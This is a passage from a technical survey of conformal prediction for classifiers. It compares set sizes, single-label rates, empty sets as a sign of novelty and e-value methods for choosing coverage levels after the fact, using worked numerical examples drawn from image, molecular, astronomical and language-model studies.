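| LLaVA 1.5 7B | 53.1% | 2.5 | 2.8 | 11.2% | 9.2 | 9.1 |

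InternVL3 8B was wrong on 9.6% of the ScienceQA questions, almost exactly the 10% miscoverage level α, and its sets averaged one label with the probability score. LLaVA 1.5 7B did little better than guessing on MMMU-Pro, and its sets averaged 9.2 labels, close to the nine needed for 90% coverage when ten options are indistinguishable.

Azad and colleagues used the version of the cumulative score that includes the candidate label's full probability. On ScienceQA, this score produced sets averaging nearly three labels, even with the model for which one label was enough.

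They conclude that more accurate models also estimate their own uncertainty better, but the set sizes are weak evidence for this. A more accurate model needs fewer labels per set to reach 90% coverage, even if its probabilities are little help in identifying its wrong answers. When nearly every set contains one label, as for InternVL3 8B on ScienceQA, set size hardly distinguishes doubtful questions from easy ones.

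Fillioux, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues (2024), in *Are foundation models for computer vision good conformal predictors?*, compared 17 large pretrained models on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, image datasets with 10, 100 and 1,000 classes. Here too, more accurate models tended to give smaller sets, whichever score they used. The probability score gave the smallest sets and the cumulative score gave the largest. On the harder datasets, however, greater accuracy made coverage with the probability score more uneven across classes, which average set size would not have revealed.

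Fillioux and colleagues found that adjusting a model's probabilities to match how often it is right made the prediction sets larger with the cumulative score and its regularised version, RAPS.

The choice of score can matter much more than the choice of model when there are many classes. *Conformal Prediction for Deep Classifier via Label Ranking* (2023) reports these averages over several classifiers:

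| Dataset | Classes | Cumulative score, α = 0.10 | RAPS, α = 0.10 | Cumulative score, α = 0.05 | RAPS, α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 1.97 | 1.79 | 2.54 | 2.39 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 7.88 | 2.99 | 13.74 | 6.42 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 20.95 | 3.29 | 44.67 | 8.57 |

Coverage was close to the target in every case. RAPS made little difference with ten classes, but with 1,000 it removed more than four fifths of the labels from the prediction sets.

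With the cumulative score, a more accurate classifier can give larger sets. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested classifiers on ImageNet-V2, a newer collection of photographs for the same 1,000 classes. At α = 0.10, a classifier with 67.8% accuracy averaged 50.8 labels per set, while one with 63.4% accuracy averaged 32.3. With RAPS, the more accurate classifier gave smaller sets, averaging 6.2 labels against 7.8. This fits their explanation that the large sets come from noise in the many tiny probabilities. Returning the same number of top labels for every photograph would have reached the same coverage with 7.5 labels for the more accurate classifier and 10.3 for the other, far fewer than with the cumulative score.

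The largest sets occur when a language model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from a vocabulary of many thousands. *Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an average of 847 tokens per set with the cumulative score and a 90% target. Restricting the vocabulary and adjusting the probabilities reduced this to 4.3 tokens, with 89.7% coverage. This method assumes that the smaller vocabulary contains the true token, which otherwise can't enter the set at any threshold.

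### A score designed to give single labels

A low average size does not guarantee many single labels. If half of the sets have one label and half have three, the average is the same as if every set had two. Wang, Sun and Dobriban (2026), in *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction*, argue that a second label often has an outsized cost, because someone then has to review the case. They look for sets that minimise

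P(more than one label) + λ × (average number of labels),

subject to coverage of at least 1−α. The number λ sets the cost of each label relative to the cost of having more than one.

They do not solve this problem exactly. Instead, they use it to derive a new conformal score, called SOCOP, and then calibrate it in the usual way, so the coverage guarantee still holds. The derivation treats each input separately. It puts a price η on coverage and chooses the set with the lowest value of

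(1 if the set has more than one label, otherwise 0) + λ × (number of labels) − η × (summed probability of the labels).

For any η, the best set consists of the most probable labels, down to some rank. As η rises, labels are added to the set and never removed. A label's score is the lowest value of η above which the set includes it.

Take the three labels with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and let λ be 0.2. The possible sets are:

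| Labels in the set | Summed probability | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1.6 |

The first label adds 0.2 to the penalty and 0.6 to the probability covered, a ratio of penalty to probability of 0.2/0.6 = 0.33. Adding only the second label would add another 1.2 to the penalty and 0.3 to the probability, a ratio of 4. Adding the second and third labels together adds 1.4 to the penalty and 0.4 to the probability, a lower ratio of 3.5. The set therefore grows directly from one label to three, and the labels' scores are 0.33, 3.5 and 3.5.

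Each possible set is a point on a graph with summed probability on the horizontal axis and cost on the vertical. The scores are the slopes of the lower convex hull, the line a string would follow if pulled tight underneath the points. The point for two labels lies above this line, so the method never returns two labels for this input. To find the line, the algorithm goes through the points from left to right and drops any that lie on or above the line between their neighbours. Once the labels are sorted by probability, this takes time proportional to the number of classes.

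The value of λ determines how often the method skips sizes. At λ = 1, the scores in the example are 1.67, 6.67 and 10, so the labels enter the set one at a time. As λ grows, each label's score becomes inversely proportional to its probability, which gives the same sets as the probability score.

At λ = 0, the first label is free, a second label costs 1, and all further labels are free. If the method adds a second label, it may as well add every other label too, since they increase coverage at no cost. The top label then has a score of 0, and every other label has a score of

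1 / (1 − probability of the top label).

An input gets only its top label if that label is probable enough. Otherwise it gets every label.

With two classes and λ above 0, the new score produces the same sets as the probability score. If the top label has probability p, its new score is λ/p and the other label's is (1+λ)/(1−p), so a less probable label always has a higher score, as it does with the probability score. At λ = 0, the sets are also the same, except that any empty set is filled with the top label. The method therefore could not have reduced the number of two-label sets in the breast cancer experiment below 33.

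### What the extra single labels cost

Wang and colleagues set the target coverage to 95% and used 100 random splits of each dataset. For ImageNet, each split had 10,000 photographs for choosing λ, 20,000 for calibration and 20,000 for testing. They also used TissueMNIST, which contains microscope images of kidney cells in eight classes, and MMLU, which contains exam questions with four possible answers. A small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, answered the exam questions.

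| Dataset and model | Score | Average labels | More than one label |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet152 | Probability score | 2.27 | 46.6% |
| | SOCOP | 2.48 | 37.0% |
| | SOCOP with λ = 0 | 249 | 24.9% |
| ImageNet, ViT-h-14 | Probability score | 1.29 | 22.4% |
| | SOCOP | 1.36 | 17.5% |
| | SOCOP with λ = 0 | 136 | 13.5% |
| TissueMNIST, ResNet-50 | Probability score | 2.65 | 78.8% |
| | SOCOP | 2.85 | 63.8% |
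| | SOCOP with λ = 0 | 4.93 | 56.2% |
| MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B | Probability score | 2.43 | 67.5% |
| | SOCOP | 2.48 | 58.7% |
| | SOCOP with λ = 0 | 2.63 | 54.4% |

For ResNet152, SOCOP gave a single label to almost 10% more of the photographs, but its sets were about 0.2 labels larger on average. RAPS did worse than SOCOP on both measures in three of these four cases. On TissueMNIST, RAPS had a very slightly smaller average set size, but 84% of its sets had more than one label.

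At λ = 0, about a quarter of the photographs got all 1,000 labels from ResNet152, which explains the average of 249. A tiny cost per label is enough to prevent this:

| λ (ResNet152 on ImageNet) | Average labels | More than one label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 249 | 24.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.08 | 27.9% |
| 0.1 | 2.75 | 33.6% |
| 1 | 2.35 | 41.9% |
| Unlimited (probability score) | 2.27 | 46.6% |

Wang and colleagues chose λ with an algorithm that looks for the bend in the curve of average set size against the share of sets with more than one label. This gives a reasonable compromise for a benchmark, but a user may weigh extra labels against multi-label sets differently. In the ResNet152 results, SOCOP's sets are better than those of the probability score if an extra label is less than about 0.47 times as bad as failing to give a single label. The probability score would be better for someone who has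 to run an expensive test for every label in the set. The λ = 0 version would beat SOCOP only if an extra label were less than about 1/2,000 as bad as failing to give a single label.

Some users can also accept more than one label; a set of two may be fine if two employees can each check one. Wang and colleagues therefore give a version that penalises only sets larger than a size the user chooses.

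Their objective counts only sets with more than one label, so it does not penalise empty sets. This hardly mattered in their experiments, where fewer than 0.01% of sets were empty with most methods and about 0.1% with RAPS. The classifiers' error rates must all have been above α = 0.05, because otherwise the λ = 0 version would not have needed to return full sets. Empty sets could be much more common with a more accurate classifier or a higher α. When Fong and Holmes set the target coverage to 80%, 18.6% of the breast cancer patients got no label and none got two, so the share of sets with more than one label was zero, the best possible value.

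### How often the single labels were wrong

A higher share of single-label sets is useful only if enough of those labels are right. Wang and colleagues do not report the singleton error rate, but for λ = 0 it follows from their results. A full set always contains the true label, so every miss is a single-label set. At 95% coverage, about 7% of the single-label sets were wrong for ResNet152 on ImageNet, and about 11% on both TissueMNIST and MMLU. In all three cases, a user who acted on the single-label sets would be wrong more often than the 5% miscoverage level.

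For other values of λ, some misses occur in larger sets, so the error rate among single-label sets could be lower. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) found that these sets contained the true label more often than the target required. It still warns against using them to improve accuracy and recommends methods that directly set an accuracy target for the answered inputs.

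Wang and colleagues measured how coverage varied with set size. They sorted the sets into five size groups, from at most one label to more than 100, and recorded the largest gap between a group's coverage and 95%. With the probability score and ResNet152, the gap averaged 19.7 percentage points. Since coverage can't exceed 100%, one group must have had coverage of only about 75%. When they chose λ to make the gap small, SOCOP reduced it to 3.9 points. Its sets then averaged 3.37 labels, and 30.4% had more than one. RAPS reduced the gap to 3.1 points, but its sets averaged 8.57 labels.

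The probability score had the smallest sets on average but the most uneven coverage. A user who sees only the average size and overall coverage would not know that sets of some sizes were much less reliable than others.

### Random splits and changed data

These experiments draw the calibration and test examples at random from the same pool, so the examples are exchangeable. With 20,000 photographs for calibration and 20,000 for testing, the measured coverage was typically within about 0.2 percentage points of the target. The experiments give a good estimate of how often a method returns sets of each size, as long as new inputs resemble those in the pool.

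Wang and colleagues recalibrated the thresholds on ImageNet-V2, whose photographs are harder for classifiers trained on the original ImageNet. Coverage therefore stayed at 95%, and the sets grew. For ResNet152 with the probability score, the average set size rose from 2.27 to 9.07 labels, and the share of sets with more than one label rose from 46.6% to 79.8%. SOCOP reduced that share to 65.5%, but its sets averaged 10.2 labels. These results show how harder photographs affect set size when a user has 4,000 newly labelled examples for calibration. They don't show what happens when thresholds from the original ImageNet are reused.

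A user without new labels has to keep the old threshold, and coverage can then fall below the target. Fillioux and colleagues tested this with altered versions of ImageNet. The cumulative score kept its coverage closest to the target, although its sets became larger. Coverage fell with the probability score, which had given the smallest sets on the original photographs.

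## Applied studies: what empty and two-label sets mean in use

Without labels for the new inputs, a user may not notice that coverage has fallen. Empty sets would be a useful warning if they appeared mainly on unfamiliar inputs, but that depends on the score. When the score is based on ordinary class probabilities, an empty set is weak evidence that an input is unfamiliar.

### Unfamiliar input or close call

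Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues distinguish two kinds of rejection, using terms from Hendrickx and colleagues. Ambiguity rejection means declining to answer when the model is uncertain because the classes overlap or some training labels are wrong. Novelty rejection means declining when it is uncertain because the data have changed since training or the input is of a rare kind. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues count empty sets as novelty rejection because no label seems likely enough, and two-label sets as ambiguity rejection because both labels do. In all their experiments, the new examples came from the same datasets as the old ones, so they did not test this on unfamiliar inputs.

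With the probability score, inputs near 50/50 can get either an empty set or a two-label set, depending on α. MAPIE's *Set prediction example in the binary classification setting* shows this on simulated data with a classifier that is right 89% of the time. At a target coverage of 90%, every point gets at least one label, and points near the border between the classes can get both. At 88%, some points get no label.

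A similar contrast appears in particle physics. In *Another Fit Bites the Dust*, Araz and Spannowsky (2025) trained neural networks to tell whether simulated jets, which are sprays of particles from a collision, came from top quarks or from ordinary background. They calibrated the networks at α = 0.10 with the probability score. Heavy jets containing many particles were hard for two of the networks to classify. For these jets, the network with 85% accuracy often returned both labels, while the one with 93% accuracy more often returned none.

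The first network's two-label sets and the second's empty sets can be explained by the choice of α, which at 10% was below the first network's error rate of 15% and above the second's 7%. This is simpler than Araz and Spannowsky's reading, which treats them as different failures, with the jets being ambiguous to the first network and the second unable to assign either label confidently. The jets came from the same simulation as the training data, so an empty set did not mean that a jet was of a new kind.

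### Spectra from classes the classifier never saw

A fairer test of the novelty view needs inputs known to be unfamiliar. In *Catching Disguised Transients with ASTRANet*, Sasli, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to sort the spectra of short-lived astronomical events, such as exploding stars, into seven classes. They left 289 spectra of 11 rarer kinds of event out of the training data. A prediction set can't contain the true label of any of these, so coverage on them is zero at every α, and the best possible result is an empty set.

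Sasli and colleagues describe their sets as using the cumulative score, but their formula is the probability score. At α = 0.20, 40% of the unfamiliar spectra got an empty set. They call an empty set a strong signal that an object probably belongs to no known class.

How strong it is depends on how often familiar spectra get empty sets too, which they do not report. Their other results give a rough range:

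- It can't be much more than 20%, because an empty set always misses and the sets miss for about 20% of familiar spectra.
- It must be at least about 7%. The classifier's top label was right for 86.6% of familiar test spectra. Every non-empty set contains the top label, so coverage can only fall from 86.6% to 80% if some sets are empty.

Empty sets were therefore two to six times as common for unfamiliar spectra as for familiar ones, so an empty set is some evidence of novelty. But unfamiliar objects are rare. If they make up 1% of 10,000 new spectra, about 40 of those 100 get an empty set, and so do roughly 660 to 2,000 familiar ones. Only about 2% to 6% of the empty sets then belong to unfamiliar objects.

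At α = 0.10, 77.5% of the unfamiliar spectra got a single label, which was always wrong. Since 89% of the familiar spectra also got a single label, a user could hardly tell the two groups apart by set size. At α = 0.05, the unfamiliar spectra got 1.82 labels on average and the familiar ones got 1.37.

One object was a blazar, a galaxy whose central black hole sends a jet of matter towards Earth. The classifier gave a 93% probability that it was a cataclysmic variable, a star that draws matter from a companion, and the prediction set at α = 0.05 contained only that wrong label. All six versions of the classifier agreed. For another object, a calcium-rich explosion, the set at α = 0.10 contained three labels.

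Sasli and colleagues built a separate detector to find new objects instead of relying on empty sets. It combines 16 measures, including how far a spectrum lies from the training examples in the classifier's internal representation. It caught 82% of unfamiliar spectra while raising false alarms on 1% of familiar ones. Without examples of outliers in its training, it caught 34%. Even that compares well with empty sets, which caught 40% but raised false alarms on at least 7% of familiar spectra. The full detector still missed six of the 11 blazars and six of the ten calcium-rich explosions.

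The passport-photo study by Yildirim and Skarga-Bandurova includes a small, unplanned test of the same kind. It had 69 photographs in which the head was too large, a fault that none of the 14 requirements covered. The training and calibration data contained no such photographs. All 69 met the 14 requirements, but the system rejected 68 of them because at least one requirement got the set {violation}, and it asked for a new photograph only once. Some of the 68 may also have had empty sets for other requirements, but a single {violation} was enough for rejection under the study's rules, so the user would have seen no warning.

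### Molecules with new scaffolds

Chemists often apply a model to molecules unlike those it was trained on. *Abstention Spends Its Budget on Local Label Variance More Than on Novelty*, by Srivastava and Kassetty, tests this situation with 1,975 molecules, some of which can pass from the blood into the brain. Each test molecule had a scaffold, or core structure, that appeared only once in the dataset.

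The study used the randomised cumulative score at α = 0.10 and filled empty sets with the top label. It also reports coverage before filling:

| Test molecules and calibration | Empty sets | Coverage before filling | Coverage after filling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | 2.6% | 90.6% | 93.0% |
| New scaffolds, calibrated on training scaffolds | 2.3% | 94.5% | 96.8% |
| New scaffolds, calibrated on new scaffolds | 5.3% | 90.1% | 95.2% |

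Empty sets were slightly less common in the second row than in the first, the opposite of what should happen if they were a sign of novelty. The comparison is rough, because the random split used a different model and had a different mix of the two classes.

The second and third rows use the same model and the same kind of test molecules, but the share of empty sets more than doubled. Only the calibration molecules differed. Calibrating on new scaffolds gave a lower threshold, which left more sets empty.

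Filling the empty sets with the top label raised coverage by nearly as much as their share of all sets, so that label must have been right for roughly nine in ten of them or more. These empty sets did not indicate novelty or ambiguity. They are expected with the randomised cumulative score, which leaves sets empty by chance when the classifier is confident.

Srivastava and Kassetty also examined which molecules a user would set aside as least reliable. They ranked molecules by set size and broke ties by how much three versions of the model disagreed. Because most prediction sets contained a single label, disagreement effectively decided the ranking. They compared it with how different a molecule was from the training molecules and how much the labels of its ten nearest training molecules varied.

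The ranking had a correlation of 0.53 with label variance and only 0.16 with novelty. Controlling for label variance reduced the correlation with novelty to 0.05. The model was therefore least certain where similar molecules had different labels, which is closer to ambiguity than to novelty. The ranking was useful here because the 10% of molecules ranked least reliable had nearly five times the average error rate.

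It worked less well on a second dataset, where the model predicted a numerical measure of how readily a molecule dissolves in fat. Errors there were more strongly linked to novelty than to label variance, so the ranking partly missed them. Calibration on the training scaffolds also gave only 84% coverage on new scaffolds, against a target of 90%.

The two explanations are hard to separate completely, because novel molecules have less similar neighbours, whose labels tend to vary more. The study also covers only one type of model and one way of dividing the molecules. The table is more direct evidence about empty sets than the study's ranking, which concerns abstention in general.

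### Scores built to detect outliers

Class probabilities are a poor way to detect novel points because they only compare the known classes with each other. *Prediction and outlier detection in classification problems* (Guan and Tibshirani, 2019) illustrates this with a logistic regression trained on two well-separated groups of points. The regression confidently assigned most new points far from both groups to one of the classes.

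One alternative is to measure how common an input is within each class, and to exclude a class if the input would be unusual there. Distant points then get empty sets, but the method doesn't account for what distinguishes the classes. In another of their examples, only one of ten measurements separates two classes. The other nine are noise, and they dominate the calculation so much that many points get both labels, although the classes are easy to tell apart.

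Their own method, BCOPS (balanced and conformal optimized prediction sets), also uses the new inputs, which do not need labels:

1. Split the labelled examples and the new inputs into two halves.
2. For each class, use one half to train a classifier that distinguishes labelled examples of that class from the new inputs.
3. Apply this classifier to the other half. Include the class in a new input's set unless the input looks less like the class than nearly all of its labelled examples do.
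4. Swap the halves and repeat.

The classifier in step 2 estimates

f_k / (f_k + f_new),

where f_k is how common an input is in class k and f_new is how common it is among the new inputs. Higher values mean a better fit.

Suppose 40% of a clinic's new images are benign, 40% are malignant and 20% come from a faulty scanner. An image typical of benign cases and never seen in malignant ones has a value of 1/1.4 = 0.71 for benign. A borderline image, equally common in both classes, has a value of 1/1.8 = 0.56 for each. An image that only the faulty scanner produces has a value near 0 for both. With a cut-off of 0.5, the borderline image gets both labels and the faulty scanner's image gets none. An ordinary classifier would give the borderline image a probability of 50% for each label, but could give the faulty scanner's image any probabilities.

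BCOPS calibrates each class separately, so on average at most a share α of the inputs from any known class get an empty set. This holds even if the classes become more or less common, as long as the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. Empty sets can still be a sign of ambiguity. If only 2% of each class were borderline and α were 0.05, the cut-off could rise to 0.71, and the borderline images would get empty sets. The method needs a batch of new inputs, so it doesn't suit a clinic that must give each patient an answer on arrival.

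Wrong training labels can also affect how often outliers get empty sets. In *Effects of label noise on the classification of outlier observations*, Barreto de Farias and de Castro (2025) trained BCOPS on handwritten digits from 0 to 5 and tested it on all ten digits, with a target coverage of 95%. The digits from 6 to 9 should have had empty sets because they weren't in the training data. When the researchers replaced some training labels at random, the share of these digits with empty sets dropped sharply within the first 10% of noise, then recovered as they added more. They found the same pattern in two simulated datasets.

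Average coverage of the known digits almost never fell below 95%, so it didn't reveal the problem. The initial drop probably happened because the threshold must admit 95% of the examples labelled as, say, a 3. Once more than 5% of these are really other digits, the threshold has to admit some that look nothing like a 3, and it can then admit unfamiliar digits too. Barreto de Farias and de Castro suggest that the sets may have included most of the classes.

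Detecting outliers alone doesn't require a set of labels. Araz and Spannowsky took networks that other researchers had trained to compress and reconstruct background jets, and used the reconstruction error as the conformal score. They calibrated a threshold on 500 background jets and flagged any new jet whose error exceeded it. The conformal guarantee limits the share of background jets that are falsely flagged, but it doesn't cover how many unfamiliar jets the method catches. At a limit of 5%, one network still caught about three quarters of the jets from two processes that produce electrons or muons. It did worst on jets from Higgs bosons that decay into gluons, because these jets look more like background.

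### Conformal sets against tuned cut-offs

With two classes, a user who acts only on single labels could use the traditional method, Chow's rule, instead of conformal prediction. Chow's rule accepts the classifier's top label if its probability is above a cut-off and gives no answer otherwise. Yildirim and Skarga-Bandurova note that the probability score with a shared threshold q̂ gives exactly this rule. The cut-off is q̂ or 1 − q̂, whichever is larger. At 90% coverage, the first clinic's threshold is 0.64, so it accepts a diagnosis only if its probability is above 0.64. At 80% coverage, its threshold is 0.43, so the cut-off is 0.57.

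Class-wise calibration gives a rule with two cut-offs, one for each label. The practical question is therefore how well conformal calibration sets them compared with tuning them directly to keep errors or abstentions low.

Yildirim and Skarga-Bandurova compared these methods on their 14 photo requirements. For each requirement, a simple classifier used the output of existing photo-checking software to predict whether the photo violated it. The conformal methods used α = 0.10, and an empty or two-label set meant a retake. With class-wise calibration, 90% of sets had one label, 4% had two and 6% were empty.

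They tuned the other rules on the same calibration data, aiming for retakes in about 10% of checks. One rule had a single cut-off. The other had two, chosen to minimise a loss of 10 for each missed violation and 1 for each false alarm. The results, averaged over five splits, were:

| Method | False alarms | Violations flagged | Violations passed | Retakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier without abstention | 4.8% | 93.7% | 6.3% | 0% |
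| One tuned cut-off | 2.7% | 80.0% | 3.9% | 9.6% |
| Two tuned cut-offs | 1.5% | 79.8% | 4.8% | 7.3% |
| Conformal, shared threshold | 3.5% | 80.8% | 4.9% | 7.4% |
| Conformal, class-wise | 3.9% | 87.8% | 3.9% | 10.4% |
| Conformal, randomised cumulative score | 2.6% | 89.0% | 3.8% | 7.2% |

Both tuned rules raised fewer false alarms (compliant cases flagged as violations) than class-wise calibration and asked for fewer retakes, but they also flagged fewer true violations outright. The single tuned cut-off sent about 16% of violations for a retake, compared with 8% for class-wise calibration. Whether that matters depends on whether a retake is likely to correct the fault.

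The losses the study used for tuning allow a rough overall comparison. Each photograph broke one of the 14 requirements, so about 71 of every 1,000 checks involved a violation. Excluding retakes, the total loss per 1,000 checks was about 48 for two tuned cut-offs, 51 for the cumulative score, 53 for one tuned cut-off, 64 for class-wise calibration, 68 for the shared threshold and 90 for the classifier without abstention. The two tuned cut-offs had an advantage because the researchers tuned them for exactly these losses.

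Surprisingly, the cumulative score produced fewer false alarms and retakes than the single tuned cut-off. But it has no class-wise guarantee and might do worse on other data.

Users also can't use α to set the number of retakes. As α fell from high values, the share of retakes first fell and then rose, as on the error-reject curves described earlier. With class-wise calibration, the share never went below about 10%, probably because each of the 14 requirements has its own α at which nearly every set contains exactly one label, and a single α can't match them all.

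Tuning a single cut-off can reduce retakes further. When Yildirim and Skarga-Bandurova aimed for 5% retakes, the single cut-off produced 4.9%, less than half the rate under class-wise calibration. It flagged almost the same share of violations (87.6%) and raised slightly fewer false alarms (3.5%), but it passed about 4.8% of violations instead of 3.9%.

### What the class-wise guarantee adds

The argument for class-wise calibration is that it limits in advance the share of violations that pass. A violation can pass only if its prediction set leaves out the label "violation", which happens for at most a share α of violations on average. The tuned rules passed few violations in this study, but their design does not guarantee this. Yildirim and Skarga-Bandurova conclude that class-wise calibration makes sense when an authority needs a documented limit on missed violations and can accept false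 alarms on an extra one to three percent of compliant cases.

By the same argument, a passport office may not need all 14 sets to be right at once. The correction that ensures this, described earlier, meant retaking 96% of photographs with a shared threshold and all of them with class-wise thresholds. But the system accepts a photograph only if every set is {compliant}, so a faulty photograph is accepted only if the set for the requirement it breaks leaves out the violation. Class-wise calibration limits the probability of this to α without the correction.

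The study could not test how this works for good photographs, because all its photographs had some fault. In one split, the system accepted none of the 925 photographs that broke one of the 14 requirements. It rejected 88% for the right reason and 6% for the wrong one, and asked for a retake of the rest.

The guarantee also holds only on average over calibration sets, and an office has just one. In a single split, measured coverage of violations ranged from 76% to 100% across the 14 requirements, partly because some requirements had few test examples.

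A tuned cut-off can also have a guarantee if there is enough extra data. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, by Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, recommends a method that chooses the cut-off so that the accepted answers reach a target accuracy with high probability. This guarantee limits the share of wrong answers among those the user sees, whereas class-wise coverage limits the share of violations that a method misses.

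Mehrtens and colleagues tested the method on tissue images classified as tumour or non-tumour. Rejecting more images at first raised the accuracy the method could guarantee, but past a certain point the guaranteed accuracy fell because too few images remained to estimate it well. The method could guarantee higher accuracy with 10,000 calibration images than with 1,000, so a user with little data may get only a weak guarantee from either method.

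### Probabilities instead of sets

MAPIE's developers advise against prediction sets for two-class problems, although their software can produce them. They recommend probability calibration instead, which adjusts the classifier's probabilities to match how often it is right. For example, among patients with a calibrated 80% probability of a benign mass, about 80% should have one.

A prediction set leaves out information that a probability contains. At 90% coverage, Ann's set was {benign}, although the classifier gave her a 6% probability of a malignant mass. A doctor who orders a biopsy whenever that probability is above 5% would order one for her, but couldn't tell from the set alone that she was above the threshold. Another doctor might use a 10% threshold and not order one. If the probabilities are accurate, each doctor can apply their own threshold to them, but the set has a single cut-off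 built in.

Mehrtens and colleagues make a related point about problems with several classes but only two possible actions. They trained a classifier to recognise seven skin conditions, with 78% accuracy. A set with several conditions can still be useful if all of them are benign. But when the researchers grouped the conditions into benign and malignant, most sets at high coverage contained both groups, so they did not help in deciding whether to treat.

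Calibrated probabilities, like coverage, can be right on average but wrong for a particular group of patients. They also don't limit the share of malignant cases that a doctor will miss, which class-wise conformal calibration does. MAPIE offers no experiment showing that people or systems make better decisions with calibrated probabilities than with sets, so its advice rests mainly on how little a two-class set can express. A user can have both probabilities and sets, since the probabilities are available before conformal calibration starts.

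### People using prediction sets

In a randomised trial, Cresswell and colleagues (2024) found that people classified more accurately with conformal sets than with fixed-size sets with the same coverage. This supports letting set size vary between inputs. It does not show whether people would do better with a set than with a calibrated probability, and the advantage may not carry over to two classes, where any set with more than one label contains both.

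Ding and colleagues, working with plant photographs, simulated an expert who always recognises the correct label if it is in the set and a guesser who picks a label from the set at random. Only coverage matters for the expert, while the guesser also needs small sets. Their prevalence-adjusted score raised accuracy for the species that users had identified worst and lowered it only slightly for those they had identified best.

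The difference between these users is large with two classes. In the earlier example of 1,000 inputs, there are 400 two-label sets and 600 singletons, 100 of which are wrong. The expert is right 900 times. The guesser is right about 700 times, 500 with singletons and 200 with two-label sets. The guesser can't tell from a two-label set which label is more probable. If the probabilities were accurate, someone who always accepted the classifier's top label would do at least as well as the guesser, because the more probable of two labels is right at least half of the time.

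Real users probably fall somewhere between these two. A two-label set might show them where to take more care if it marked the cases that people also find hard, but the evidence that it does is weak. *Monte Carlo conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in radio galaxy classification* (2026) cites work by Hagos and Lundström, who compared set sizes with human annotations on several datasets with overlapping classes and found only a weak or very weak correlation. A large set may reflect the classifier's difficulty with an image that people find easy, and an image on which experts disagree may get a single label.

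Hullman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, argue that researchers still know little about how people use prediction sets, despite the method's popularity. They point out that research puts coverage ahead of other things a decision maker may care about, such as losses from wrong decisions or set size. They propose comparing people's performance with what they could achieve by following particular strategies, such as those of the expert and the guesser. They also warn against using any single experiment to decide which coverage level or algorithm is best for people in general, because people can use the sets differently when the task changes.

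## Methods that let the level vary: their guarantees and tests

A doctor who gets both labels for a patient can get a single one by raising α. Bea's set contains both diagnoses at α = 0.10 but only "benign" at α = 0.15, so a doctor might report that diagnosis with 85% coverage. However, the ordinary guarantee covers only a level chosen before anyone has seen the data. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Adaptive Coverage Policies in Conformal Prediction*, give a similar example, in which a doctor who gets seven possible diagnoses at 99% coverage would probably prefer the three that remain at 98%. They compare choosing the level this way to p-hacking, in which researchers vary an analysis until it gives a significant result.

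### Raising the level until one label remains

This can go badly wrong, as the pure-noise example shows. With plenty of calibration data, each diagnosis's p-value is a random number between 0 and 1. For each patient, an analyst raises α until only one label remains, then reports that α.

The reported miscoverage level is the smaller of the two p-values, which averages 1/3, but the remaining label is wrong half of the time. The error rate is just as high among the most confident reports. The smaller p-value is at most 0.10 for about 190 of 1,000 patients, so the analyst reports coverage of at least 90% for them, but about 95 of their labels are wrong.

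The analyst goes wrong by picking the smaller of the two p-values for each patient. More calibration data would not help, because each p-value is correct on its own.

### Comparing a score with the average

Methods that allow a level chosen afterwards replace p-values with e-values. An e-value is a nonnegative statistic whose mean is at most one if the hypothesis is true, so a large value is evidence against the hypothesis. Here the hypothesis is that the candidate label is the true one. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan use this e-value:

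e = candidate's score ÷ average of the n calibration scores and the candidate's score.

For the true label, the ratio of the test score to the average of all n+1 scores has a mean of exactly one. Dividing all n+1 scores by their average gives ratios that average one. Because the scores are exchangeable, each ratio has the same mean, so that mean must be one.

By Markov's inequality, the true label's e-value is 1/α or more with probability at most α. For example, a nonnegative quantity with mean one can't reach 10 more than 10% of the time, because those cases alone would push the mean above one. The set of all labels with an e-value below 1/α therefore has coverage of at least 1−α.

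This example again uses two species of iris. The score is the distance from a flower to the nearest training flower of the candidate species. True labels score 0.2 on average, and there is plenty of calibration data. Two new flowers are each 0.1 from the nearest training setosa.

- The first is 1.0 from the nearest versicolor, so versicolor has an e-value of 1.0/0.2 = 5. The set drops versicolor once 1/α is 5 or less, so a single label costs α = 0.2.
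- The second is 0.4 from the nearest versicolor, which gives an e-value of 2. A single label costs α = 0.5.

With only 99 calibration flowers, the values of α needed for removal would be 0.208 and 0.505, because the average includes the candidate's own score. If versicolor's score were no higher than the average, no α below 1 would remove it.

### An inequality that holds for any level

Write α̃ for a level that may depend on the calibration data and on the new input. If the set at level α̃ misses the true label, then that label's e-value is at least 1/α̃. So for every input, however anyone chose α̃,

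(1 if the set misses, otherwise 0) ÷ α̃ ≤ e-value of the true label.

The right-hand side has mean one, so the left-hand side has a mean of at most one:

average of [(1 if the set misses, otherwise 0) ÷ α̃] ≤ 1.

If α̃ is constant, this is the ordinary guarantee. Otherwise, each miss is weighted by 1/α̃, which is 20 at a reported level of 0.05 but only 2 at 0.5, and the average weight per prediction, counting correct predictions as 0, can't exceed 1. The analyst who used p-values on pure noise would average about 6.5 with 1,000 calibration examples. The scores themselves average 0.5 and none exceeds 1, so with e-values no patient could get a single label at a level below 0.5. A level that high is accurate, since half of the labels are wrong.

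The inequality averages over all inputs and calibration sets. It implies that at most 10% of all inputs have a wrong label reported at 0.10 or lower. If only 15% of inputs have levels that low, two thirds of their labels could still be wrong, so the inequality does not guarantee that labels reported at 0.10 are wrong at most 10% of the time.

### Fixing the size and reporting the level

In *Backward Conformal Prediction*, Gauthier and colleagues use this freedom to control the size of the set.

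1. Choose the largest acceptable number of labels. It may be a constant, or a rule that looks at the calibration data and the new input.
2. For the new input, find the smallest α at which the e-value set is no larger than that. Call it α̃ and return the set.
3. Repeat step 2 for each calibration example in turn, treating it as the new input and the rest as the calibration set. The average of these levels is the leave-one-out estimate of the average α̃.

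They let the user decide, from the estimate in step 3, whether to trust the sets.

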